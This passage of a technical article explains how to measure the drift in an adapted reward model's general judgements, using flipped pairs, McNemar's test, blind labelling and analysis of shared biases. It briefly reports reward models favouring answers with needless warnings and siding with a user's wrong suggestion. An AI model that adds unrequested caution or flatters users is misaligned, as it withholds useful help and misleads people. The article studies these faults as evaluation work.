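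More recently, in *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) adapted a reward model to long documents, which is a change of format more than of subject. They extended its limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens using two standard methods. Both somewhat improved its judgement of long texts but significantly lowered its accuracy on RewardBench, the short-text predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. One of the methods involves no training and only changes how the model represents each token's position, so general judgement can deteriorate even without new preference data. Tang and colleagues then mixed general preference data into their long-document training. They report that RewardBench accuracy held up or improved, while the average score on their long-document benchmark rose from 27.5% to 43.7%.

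Published benchmark tables often make it hard to find what adaptation changed. *Writing-Zero* (2025) lists a writing reward model with 92.9% on RewardBench and a general model from Skywork with 94.3%. On creative writing, the writing model leads by 64.7% to 56.4%. This gap between two different models is much weaker evidence of a good trade than one model's results before and after adaptation would be.

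Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained separate small reward models for chat, reasoning and safety. Their overall accuracy of 86.4% is an average of the three models' scores, each in its own category, so it doesn't show how well the reasoning specialist judges chat responses. The specialists' skills may not combine easily. A single model of the same size trained on all the data reached only 75.6%, and averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a model that did well in every category.

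### Building the panel

The categories should cover what people will use the model for, plus any topic where a mistake could do harm. For a reward model adapted to medicine, that might mean cooking, travel, coding, maths, creative writing, and everyday advice on money, law and relationships. A hundred prompts per category is a reasonable minimum. With one pair per prompt and no flips in 100 pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With no flips in 20 pairs, it could be as high as 14%.

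The panel should include some categories close to the training domain and others far from it. If the training domain is medicine, nutrition and first aid are close, financial advice is further away, and questions about historical figures are further still. A panel of only close categories can exaggerate how widely a change has spread, while a panel of only distant ones can miss it. The panel should also include the training domain, with its results kept separate because the team wants the model to change there.

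"General" prompts shouldn't all come from one dataset either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a smaller model's judgements and tested them on several datasets. One model, trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of helpfulness preferences, beat the smaller model by 0.3 points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.7 on another helpfulness dataset, but was 2.6 points worse on a third. These models started from language models rather than a general reward model, so the figures don't measure domain adaptation, but they show how much a verdict on "helpfulness" can depend on who wrote the prompts and labels.

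Responses should come from several language models, including the one that the reward model will help to train. *RewardBench 2* draws on 20 models and some human writers, and about 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The difficulty of the answers should vary too. The harmful versions lost only about a point in the benchmark's Focus category, where the wrong answers are deliberately off topic. When a pair tests a specific fault, such as harmful advice, the two answers should be similar in length, tone and hedging. Puri and Prakash had their language model write the sound and harmful answers in separate passes, because answers written together might contrast in style as well as substance.

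A report needs to give results by category, because an average can hide a severe failure in one category. Suppose 25 of the 500 prompts in a panel ask for everyday advice, and the adapted model flips 97.6% of the pairs there and 2% of the pairs elsewhere. The overall flip rate is 6.8% and tau is 0.86, which looks good, but tau for the advice prompts alone is −0.95. For each category, the report should include the number of prompts, the slope, the ratio of standard deviations and the number of flips.

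The last component is a benign control adapter. The team trains it from the same base reward model, with the same settings and number of pairs, on preferences that should have no effect outside the domain, and then runs the panel on both adapted models. Compression or flips that appear in both probably come from fine-tuning itself, while a category that changes much more in the medical model deserves a closer look. The training method also has to match. Puri and Prakash's control flipped 9.5% of the advice pairs with LoRA and 19.4% when they trained all the weights. The preferred and rejected answers in the control data should match in length and hedging, which they did not in Puri and Prakash's data. Training a few controls with different seeds would also measure the noise floor.

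## Pairs on which the models disagree: finding, labelling and reading them

A panel without labels can show that the adapted model has flipped 8% of the pairs, but not whether its accuracy rose or fell as a result. Only the flipped pairs need labels to determine this, because a pair that both models order the same way has no effect on the difference in their accuracy.

### Why the flips settle the accuracy difference

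Take N pairs, each with one better answer, and suppose neither model ties any of them. Let a_i be 1 if the adapted model scores the better answer of pair i higher, and 0 if it doesn't. Let b_i be the same for the base reward model. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{adapted}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - b_i)$$

When both models order a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so a_i − b_i is 0 whichever answer is better. On a flip, exactly one model is right, so the term is +1 or −1. If the adapted model is right on n_A flips and the base reward model on n_B, the sum reduces to

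$$\text{acc}_{\text{adapted}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}} = \frac{n_A - n_B}{N}$$

Suppose the panel has 1,000 pairs and 80 flips, and the adapted model is right on 30 of the flips and the base reward model on 50. The adapted model is then right on 20 fewer pairs, so its accuracy is 2 percentage points lower, and measuring this took 80 labels. Even without labels, the flip rate, which can be calculated directly from tau, limits the change in accuracy to at most 8 points in either direction.

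The shortcut doesn't work for every measure. Safety filters turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts, and teams often judge these by F1, which combines the share of unsafe answers that a filter catches with the share of flagged answers that are actually unsafe. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. One classifier marks six items as positive, and the other marks only three of those six. Just one of the three disputed items is truly positive, so the second classifier leads by 10 points in accuracy. If both classifiers marked the other three positives, the second also leads on F1, by 0.86 to 0.80. If neither marked them, it trails by 0 to 0.20, even though the labels on the disputed items are the same.

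Labelling the flips also doesn't show how accurate either model is. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts on which at least one of two language models had disagreed with human annotators. Many of the apparent model errors were the annotators' mistakes, which would put GPT-4o's accuracy at 91%. The paper calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the texts on which the model and the annotators agreed. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness when, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) notes, models share training data.

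Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, avoid this problem by starting with an algorithm whose performance they already know. They label only the cases on which it disagrees with a new one. In simulations, this took over 90% fewer labels for the same sensitivity and specificity. Similarly, if the base reward model is right on 84% of general pairs and the adapted model is 2 points worse, the adapted model is right on 82%. But the 84% has to hold for the team's own prompts, and a figure from a public benchmark may not.

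A small net change in accuracy can hide many changes on individual cases. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a case that only the old model gets right a *negative flip*, and one that only the new model gets right a *positive flip*. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate but gave different answers for 10.4% of the images. In the reward model example, the net loss is 2%, but the adapted model newly misjudges 5% of pairs.

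Yan and colleagues also reduced negative flips by adding a loss term that keeps the new model close to the old one, especially on examples the old one got right. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate barely changed. A similar term might help when adapting a reward model, but it would need labelled general pairs, and the published tests cover only image classifiers.

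### McNemar's test

If neither model were more accurate than the other on general pairs, each flip would be equally likely to favour either one. The 80 flips would then split like 80 coin tosses. Each toss adds +1 or −1 to n_A − n_B, so the variance of this difference equals the number of flips. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, divides the squared difference by that variance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B} = \frac{(30 - 50)^2}{80} = 5.0$$

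With one degree of freedom, a value of 5.0 gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The test doesn't use the 920 pairs on which the models agree, but those pairs do affect the size of the loss, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when there are few flips. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares classifiers with this test, switches to the binomial distribution when there are fewer than 20 discordant cases. It uses the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this version performs well, whereas the ordinary exact test is too cautious. If the adapted model wins 4 of 16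 flips, for example, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.077 and the mid-p version gives 0.049, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level.

McNemar's test assumes that the flips are independent, but flips from the same prompt are not. The simplest solution is to use one pair per prompt. A team with several pairs per prompt can resample whole prompts instead, as it would for tau.

A significant loss may still come from fine-tuning in general, so the control adapter's flips need labels too.

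### Near-ties, confident flips and collapsed margins

The identity weights every flip equally, but some flips are much more informative than others about what training changed. The margins help distinguish them if each is divided by its own model's within-prompt standard deviation. The values in this table are invented.

| Type of disagreement | Base margin (in SDs) | Adapted margin (in SDs) |
|---|---|---|
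| Near-tie flip | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Confident flip | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Collapse without a flip | 1.5 | 0.1 |

In a near-tie flip, both models give the two answers nearly equal scores, and people will often find them about equally good too. Rounding or a different training seed could have reversed the order. A reasonable cut-off for a near tie is the margin below which adapted models trained with different seeds often disagree.

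In a confident flip, training has reversed a clear preference, so these are the flips to read first. In some other flips, only one model is confident. If the base reward model slightly prefers one answer and the adapted model strongly prefers the other, training has probably taught the model a distinction it didn't make before.

When a margin collapses without a flip, neither accuracy nor tau changes. A collapse counts only if it exceeds the model's general compression of scores. In the wine-stain example, C's lead over D fell from 4 points to 0.8, but only from 1.18 to 1.04 in standard deviations.

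A collapse can be an early stage of a flip. Early in Puri and Prakash's medical run, the sound answer had lost most of its average lead, but most of the flips came later. A team that plans further training should therefore monitor collapsed pairs, even though they have not yet reduced accuracy.

### Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition

A panel with 3,000 pairs can easily contain several hundred flips, which is a lot to read. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose PMDC, a method for choosing a few pairs to label, in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They designed it to rank different reward models against each other.

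PMDC first rescales each model's scores so that its lowest score on the whole dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$r'(x, y) = \frac{r(x, y) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

For models 1 and 2, it then selects the prompt and the two answers with the greatest difference between the rescaled margins:

$$\arg\max_{x,\,y,\,y'} \Big|\big[r'_1(x, y) - r'_1(x, y')\big] - \big[r'_2(x, y) - r'_2(x, y')\big]\Big|$$

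It then removes that pair and selects the next, repeating this up to a chosen number of pairs. One of the selected prompts asks what will happen if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. One reward model gave the shorter of two answers 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, a margin of 0.588. The other model gave them 0.596 and 0.745, a margin of −0.149, so the discrepancy is 0.737.

An *oracle*, here the language model Claude Sonnet 4, then picks the better answer. A reward model scores a win only if it agrees with the oracle and its opponent doesn't, so a selected pair that isn't a flip doesn't affect the ranking. Finally, a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

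Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five answers each. For each of the 45 combinations of two models, they took the ten most extreme pairs of answers, so the oracle judged 450 pairs instead of all 10,000. The reward models' agreement with the oracle ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%. The Llama-based Skywork model that Puri and Prakash later adapted agreed least, even though it does very well on *RewardBench 2*.

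The 24.9% agreement covers only pairs on which models disagreed strongly, so it is not an accuracy. The ten models average 49.9%, as expected if nearly all the selected pairs were flips, since each flip makes one model right and the other wrong.

The oracle's own preferences may explain part of the gap. In the lemming example, both answers correctly explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth, and the oracle chose the longer one. Luo and colleagues attribute such cases to the losing model's bias towards short answers, but an oracle biased towards long answers would produce the same result. They compared the oracle's choices with those of three human researchers on 200 pairs. Claude matched the human majority on 94.5% of pairs, GLM-4-Plus on 93.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.5%. So the preference is not peculiar to one language model, although three researchers are a small sample of human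 preferences.

A reward model's reported score on *RewardBench 2* rose from 0.568 to 0.599 after it was fine-tuned on 4,500 of the selected pairs.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Focus | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Maths | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.366 | 0.381 |
| Safety | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Ties | 0.570 | 0.641 |
| Reported overall | 0.568 | 0.599 |

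The gain is probably smaller than reported. The six scores before fine-tuning average 0.568, as reported, but the six afterwards average 0.580, so the improvement is 1.2 points instead of 3.1. The largest gain is in Ties, the smallest category, while scores fell in Focus and Safety, two of the largest. Luo and colleagues suggest that the set was too small and covered too few domains. They report no comparison with 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so the result doesn't show that choosing extreme pairs helped.

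### The rule applied to a base model and its adapted version

PMDC's selection rule suits a base reward model and its adapted version less well, because adaptation often compresses the margins. Suppose every margin shrinks to exactly a fifth of its former size and nobody rescales the scores. A pair with a base margin of m then has a discrepancy of

$$\left|m - \tfrac{m}{5}\right| = 0.8\,|m|$$

The rule therefore selects the pairs on which the base reward model was most confident. None of them is a flip, so labelling them gives no information about which model is more accurate.

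Min-max scaling would correct this case, but it depends on only two scores per model. The table below applies the rule to the wine-stain answers. In the last column, the panel also includes a blank answer, which the base reward model scores at −3 and the adapted one at −7.6.

| Pair | Discrepancy, raw scores | Min-max scaled | Min-max scaled, with blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the flip) | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
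| A and C | 4.2 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| A and D | 7.4 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| B and C | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| B and D | 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| C and D | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

With raw scores, the only flip ranks fifth of the six pairs. The top pair is A and D, where both models prefer the full method to the carpet instructions. Min-max scaling moves the flip to first place. The blank answer then widens the adapted model's range from 2 to 10, and the flip drops back to fifth.

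On a full panel, the range also depends on how much the offsets differ between prompts, so min-max scaling, like whitening, can leave most of the compression in place.

It is safer to keep only the flips and rank them by

$$D = \left|\frac{m_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{base}}} - \frac{m_{\text{adapted}}}{s_{\text{adapted}}}\right|$$

where m is a model's margin and s its standard deviation within prompts over the whole panel. On a flip the two margins have opposite signs, so D is the sum of their sizes and the most confident flips come first. For A and B, using the standard deviations of this one prompt, D is 0.59 + 0.52, or 1.11. Collapsed margins need a separate list, with the pairs that kept their order but lost the most margin in standard deviations.

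### Which flips to label

The extreme flips are good for finding out what kinds of mistake the adapted model makes, but not for estimating how much accuracy it has gained or lost. That estimate needs a random sample. If f is the flip rate and p is the share of sampled flips that the adapted model wins, then

$$\text{net change in accuracy} = f\,(2p - 1)$$

Suppose a panel of 3,000 pairs has 300 flips, and the team labels 100 of them at random. If the adapted model is right on 38, the estimated change in accuracy is 0.10 × (2 × 0.38 − 1), a loss of 2.4 percentage points. Assuming the flips are independent, the 95% confidence interval is a loss of 0.5 to 4.3 points.

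Looking only at the most extreme flips can give a very different answer. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 80 flips, the adapted model wins only 2 of the 10 most confident flips but 28 of the other 70. The team would estimate a loss of 4.8 points from the top 10 alone, when the real loss is 2 points.

Luo and colleagues report that rankings based on ten random pairs per combination of models varied much more between runs than those based on ten extreme pairs. But the models agree on most random pairs. At a flip rate of 23%, about average for the public reward models that Christian and colleagues studied, ten random pairs contain only two or three flips. The result therefore isn't an argument against sampling at random from among the flips.

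A team that wants both an estimate and a list of failures can label all the confident flips and a random sample of the rest, then work out the net change for each group and add the two. In the example, the confident flips are 1% of all pairs and lose 0.6 points, and the others are 7% and lose 1.4 points, which gives the correct total loss of 2 points.

### Blind adjudication

The people or language models that label the flips shouldn't know which model preferred which answer. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects the medical model to be too cautious may see too much caution in whatever it chose. The team should hide the scores and model names, and put the two answers in random order. Mixing in some pairs on which the models agree also helps, so that reviewers can't assume every pair is contentious. The team should write down the criteria before anyone looks at the flips.

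Reviewers also need a way to say that neither answer is better. Luo and colleagues' published prompt requires the oracle to choose answer 1 or answer 2. When the answers are nearly tied, a forced choice is random at best, and at worst it reflects a preference for length or formatting.

*Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) offers a more useful set of verdicts. It examines 100 cases in which at least two automated methods disagreed with the existing label, and judges whether the label was wrong, the methods were wrong, the task definition allowed more than one answer, or there was too little information to tell. For flips, the equivalent verdicts are that the adapted model is right, the base reward model is right, both orders are defensible, or the text gives too little information to tell. The last two count for neither model. Many "both defensible" verdicts suggest that the team hasn't settled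 what it wants from a good answer.

Reviewers' mistakes tend to make a real difference look smaller. If a reviewer mislabels a random share e of the flips, the measured change is on average the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. A loss of 2 points looks like about 1.8 at a 6% error rate and 0.8 at 30%. Non-random errors are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. For example, a reviewer who favours long answers would unfairly penalise an adapted model that has learned to prefer short ones.

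Language models are cheap reviewers, but they are less reliable on hard cases. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether cited web pages were relevant to a claim and supported it. They disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions, which a human then settled. On these, individual models matched the human's verdict 38–85% of the time for relevance and 43–67% for factual support.

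These figures are much lower than the 92.5–94.5% that Luo and colleagues found, but the two studies selected their cases differently. Leung and colleagues looked at cases on which the language models disagreed, so at least one of them had to differ from the human. PMDC selects pairs on which reward models disagree, and the three language models agreed with one another on 94.5–96% of those. It makes sense to have two or three language models judge every sampled flip, with the answers in both orders, and to send a flip to people whenever the verdicts differ. People should also check some of the unanimous verdicts, since language models can share a bias.

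### Grouping flips by theme

The verdicts show how much accuracy the adapted model has lost, and sorting the flips into themes helps explain why. This table continues the example of 80 flips, and its themes and counts are invented.

| Why the adapted model seems to prefer its answer | Flips | Adapted model right | Base reward model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds a warning or advises seeing a professional | 32 | 4 | 28 |
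| It is shorter | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| It avoids a factual error | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| No clear reason | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The warnings account for 24 lost pairs, more than the net loss of 20. The team could respond by adding general preference pairs in which a needless warning makes an answer worse. Whoever sorts the flips shouldn't see the verdicts, because it is easy to invent a theme that fits known losses.

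Reading pairs is a good way to come up with themes, but a plausible explanation may still be wrong. If the answer with a warning is also longer and better organised, any of these features could have caused the flip. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by rewriting the answers. A language model reads a prompt with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and proposes features that might raise the reward model's score. For each feature, another language model adds it to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

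One of their prompts asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed feature is answering the question directly before giving context. Adding a plain statement that cattle cannot fly to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer away from the start of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

He and colleagues then trained the system to prefer explanations that had passed both tests. Even so, only 38–48% of its new explanations passed both, depending on the models involved, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training. An untested explanation is therefore more likely to fail than to pass. The system also removes duplicates and groups the explanations into general themes. For one reward model, these included preferences for direct answers, a friendly tone and numbered steps.

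*RewardExplainer* explains one reward model at a time, so applying it to flips requires scoring every rewrite with both models. In the wine-stain example, the team would add the warning about a hidden patch to A and remove it from B. If the warning raises the adapted model's scores by half a standard deviation and barely changes the base reward model's scores, it probably contributed to the flip. If both models' scores change equally, the cause is something else.

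Themes can also come from quirks of the training data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned language model with its original version by finding the words that fine-tuning had made more likely in ordinary text, then grouping those that tended to rise together. The training documents contained false facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. One group of words concerned baking and another code, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings. Similarly, a reward model trained on data like Puri and Prakash's politeness pairs might learn to give higher scores to responses with exclamation marks.

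Searching through many themes will turn up some uneven splits by chance. The 28 to 4 split on warnings gives a McNemar statistic of 18, which is far too large for chance to explain. The apparent gain on factual errors, 9 to 3, has a mid-p value of 0.09, so the team would need more such flips from new prompts before relying on it.

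## The base model is not the truth

Labelling flips takes time, and a team in a hurry may prefer to read the flip rate as a measure of damage. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The base reward model was good at judging general prompts.
2. The adapted model orders some general pairs differently.
3. Therefore the adapted model has become worse at judging general prompts.

The shared panel establishes the second premise, and the first is often true. But the conclusion also requires the base reward model to have been right on most of the pairs that flipped, and a good model can be wrong on many of those. The 21 top models listed in *RewardBench 2* pick the correct answer out of four on only 35–66% of the prompts that test precise instruction following. The Llama-based Skywork model, which leads that list, agreed with the oracle on only a quarter of the pairs that Luo and colleagues selected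 for extreme disagreement.

The argument did hold for Puri and Prakash's 799 advice pairs. Their base reward models ranked every pair correctly, so every flip was an error.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that neither model ties any pair. Let a be the base reward model's accuracy, g the share of pairs that both models order the same way, and x the share that both get right. The base reward model is then right on a − x of the pairs through flips. Flips make up 1 − g of all pairs, and the adapted model is right on those that the base gets wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

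$$a' = x + (1 - g) - (a - x) = 2x + 1 - a - g$$

The unknown x can't exceed either a or g. It also can't be less than 0 or less than a + g − 1, since the base reward model can't be right on more flips than there are. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$|a + g - 1| \;\le\; a' \;\le\; 1 - |a - g|$$

If the base reward model is 80% accurate and the adapted model agrees with it 90% of the time, the adapted model's accuracy is between 70% and 90%. It is 70% if the base model is right on every flip, which is what treating the base as the truth assumes, and 90% if the adapted model is right on every flip.

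The bounds sometimes prove a decline. If the base reward model is always right, both bounds equal g. More generally, the adapted model must be worse than the base if the flip rate is more than twice the base's error rate. Even if the adapted model corrected all of the base's errors, the remaining flips would be new errors, and they would outnumber the corrections.

The same bounds apply to picking the best of four answers if g is top-choice agreement and a + g is at least 1. The next table uses the Llama-based Skywork model's published accuracies from *RewardBench 2*, assuming that an adapted version picks the same top answer on 90% of the prompts in each category.

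| Category | Base accuracy | Possible accuracy of the adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 98.4% | 88.4–91.6% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 86.7–93.3% |
| Factuality | 84.6% | 74.6–94.6% |
| Maths | 77.6% | 67.6–87.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3% | 56.3–76.3% |

In Focus, 10% disagreement means a loss of at least 6.8 points, and in Safety at least 3.4. In the other three categories, the same level of disagreement could mean anything from a 10-point gain to a 10-point loss. Unlabelled flips are therefore much stronger evidence of harm where the base reward model was nearly perfect.

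### Corrected errors and shared errors

Treating the base model as the truth leads to two mistakes. One is to count corrected errors as drift. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs and 80 flips, the adapted model was right on 30 of the flips. Reading the 8% flip rate as damage lumps those 30 in with the 50 it got wrong.

The opposite mistake is to count a shared error as a success. When both models prefer the worse answer, the pair raises tau just as much as one that both get right. Comparing the two models' scores can't identify these pairs, but knowing the base model's accuracy gives a lower bound on how many there are. The share of pairs that both models get right, x, is at most a, so the share that both get wrong is at least g − a. If the base reward model is right on 83% of pairs and the models agree on 92%, at least 9% of the pairs are shared errors.

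An adapted reward model and its base probably share many errors, because strong reward models have systematic biases and the adapted model starts with its base's weights. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the two that Puri and Prakash adapted. In one test, they took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, added a wrong answer to the user's message as a suggestion, and counted how often the model then scored the suggested answer highest.

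| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% |

The selection of questions makes these figures more telling, because each model had already identified the right answer when the user suggested nothing.

Another test added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models preferred wrong answers without the phrase to wrong answers with it. When the right answer had the phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A base reward model and its adapted version could both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, and this would count as agreement on a panel.

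Length bias varied more between models. The researchers had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The old DeBERTa-based model favoured the long solutions, while several newer models scored them so low that a short wrong answer sometimes scored higher. Since the direction of the bias differs between models, comparing with an unrelated reward model could expose it. That comparison would be less likely to expose the bias against hedging, which all five models share.

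The underlying language model is another source of shared error. *RewardBench 2* describes an experiment in which reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and for Tulu, a family of models derived from Llama. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers grouped the reward models by their preference data. The test didn't require the answers to be equally good, because it compared how different reward models ranked the same answers.

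Fein and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to style. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The absolute correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had values of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

A base reward model and its adapted version share an underlying language model, so they probably share such a bias. This is an inference, because neither study scored a reward model before and after domain adaptation. Adaptation can change some biases. For example, Puri and Prakash's politeness control became more favourable to hedging. But there is no obvious reason why a small set of medical preferences would remove a bias towards agreeing with users about maths.

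### When disagreement is an improvement

Fein and colleagues also changed reward models on purpose to correct their biases. To find the direction in the network that represents hedging, they averaged the final activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction, p, from every activation h:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

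With the scalar head w from earlier, the score changes from wᵀh to

$$w^{\top}h - (p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$$

How much each answer's score changes therefore depends on how strongly its activation points in the hedging direction. This can reverse the ranking of two answers to the same prompt.

After the change, all five models penalised hedging less. They still preferred the direct version when they could identify the right answer, but preferred the hedged one when they couldn't. Mean accuracy on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1%. Removing a length direction in the same way raised the average accuracy of best-of-64 selection on maths problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are modest, but on a shared panel the corrected models' flips would count as drift from the originals, even where the originals were wrong.

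Another case comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a small model (the supervisor) labels training data for a larger one (the student) to test whether the student can surpass it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured how often the two made the same prediction on test questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some of its errors.

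The researchers then added a loss term that encourages confident predictions, including ones that contradict the supervisor. This reduced the copying. In a handful of the settings where it worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor. Scoring those students by their agreement with the supervisor would have understated their accuracy.

Le and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with reward models, using a teacher with about 1 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Their training method raised one student's lead over its teacher from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points on a helpfulness dataset that neither had trained on. When that student and its teacher disagreed, the student was right more often than it was wrong, and by the flip identity the difference was 4.4% of all pairs.

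An adapted reward model usually has less room to improve than the students in the weak-to-strong experiments. It is the same size as its base, and it can improve on general prompts only if what it learns from the domain data carries over. For instance, medical preferences might make a model better at spotting unsupported claims, but they are unlikely to teach it much about train tickets. The weak-to-strong results show that disagreement with an imperfect reference can be an improvement, but not how often it is one after domain adaptation.

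### Pairs on which people divide

Some pairs have no single right order. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. In 45.6% of the pairs, at least one person preferred one answer overall and at least one preferred the other. People agreed much more on harmlessness, where their judgements were fully consistent in 87.1% of cases.

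In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers. They collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers and found that people often disagreed about which answer was better. The scores of six top-ranked reward models correlated less with the human judgements on pairs where people disagreed, and on pairs that people considered similar in quality.

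Part of that drop is probably a statistical effect. When people rate two answers about equally, the average human preference is close to zero, so a set of such pairs has little variation for any model to predict. Jiang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people value equally.

Their measure of disagreement on a pair is

$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

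where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of people who prefer each answer and C_tie the number who see no difference. If 12 people prefer one answer, 9 prefer the other and 4 call it a tie, the result is 0.44. It is 0 if everyone prefers the same answer and 0.5 if people split evenly. The result is also 0.5 if all 25 people call the pair a tie, so a team that borrows the formula should count ties separately.

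A flip on a contested pair matters less than one on a pair with a clear answer. Let q be the share of people who prefer the answer that the base reward model chose. After a flip, the model's chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person goes from q to 1 − q, a change of

$$1 - 2q$$

When the adapted model flips the base model's preference on a pair, the expected number of pairs on which it agrees with a random person falls by 1 if everyone agreed with the base model, but by only 0.04 if 13 of 25 people did. Eighty flips of the second kind in a panel of 1,000 pairs would lower expected agreement by only 0.3 percentage points.

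Contested pairs are hard to recognise from a few labels. If people are evenly divided on a pair, three labellers will all agree a quarter of the time. A team can't afford 25 labels for every flip, but it could collect more for flips on which the first few reviewers differ. More labels won't settle every case, because half of users may want a warning to test a hidden patch of the shirt while the other half find it tiresome.

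### The case for continuity

The tempting argument has a more careful version, which is about what to expect before anyone labels the flips. Suppose the medical training disturbs general scores at random, with no connection to which answer is better. It will mostly flip pairs with narrow margins. The base reward model is less accurate on those than on others, but it should still do better than chance. If it is right on 60% of them, the adapted model wins 40% of the flips. At a flip rate of 8%, the expected change in accuracy is

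$$0.08 \times (2 \times 0.4 - 1) = -0.016$$

or a loss of 1.6 points. So if the domain data contain nothing useful about general prompts, a small loss is the reasonable expectation. The declines that Cheng and colleagues measured after ordinary adaptation fit this expectation. But 1.6 points is far less than 8, and the estimate no longer holds if the domain data teach the model something relevant or, as with Puri and Prakash's harmful advice, something wrong.

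There is also evidence that staying close to a good starting point helps. Le and colleagues' method, called ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's internal activations for a response move away from those of the pretrained model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The anchor term is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations, usually at the last layer. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of gains on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. But the penalty applies only to activations, so the model's verdicts can still differ. The method also anchors to the pretrained language model, so a team adapting a reward model would have to test whether anchoring to the base reward model works as well.

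Continuity also has practical value. A company that has tested and deployed the base reward model has chosen thresholds, a KL penalty and perhaps a set of known exceptions to suit that model's scores, and its staff know roughly how the model fails. The adapted model has not been tested this way on the flipped pairs, and even a correct flip can cause trouble if another part of the system was compensating for the old error. Confident flips are therefore worth reviewing before release, whichever model is right.

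Continuity is a reason to review the flips, but a much weaker reason to reverse one that reviewers have judged to be a correction. It also doesn't justify the errors that both models make, which the company has had all along.

### Labelling some of the agreements

The simplest way to estimate shared errors is to label a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. In the example with 1,000 pairs, suppose the team also labels 100 of the 920 agreements and finds that both models are wrong on 15. Scaling up to all 920 gives an estimated 138 shared errors and 782 shared successes.

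| Pairs | Number | Base reward model right | Adapted model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements (estimated) | 920 | 782 | 782 |
| Flips | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 832 | 812 |

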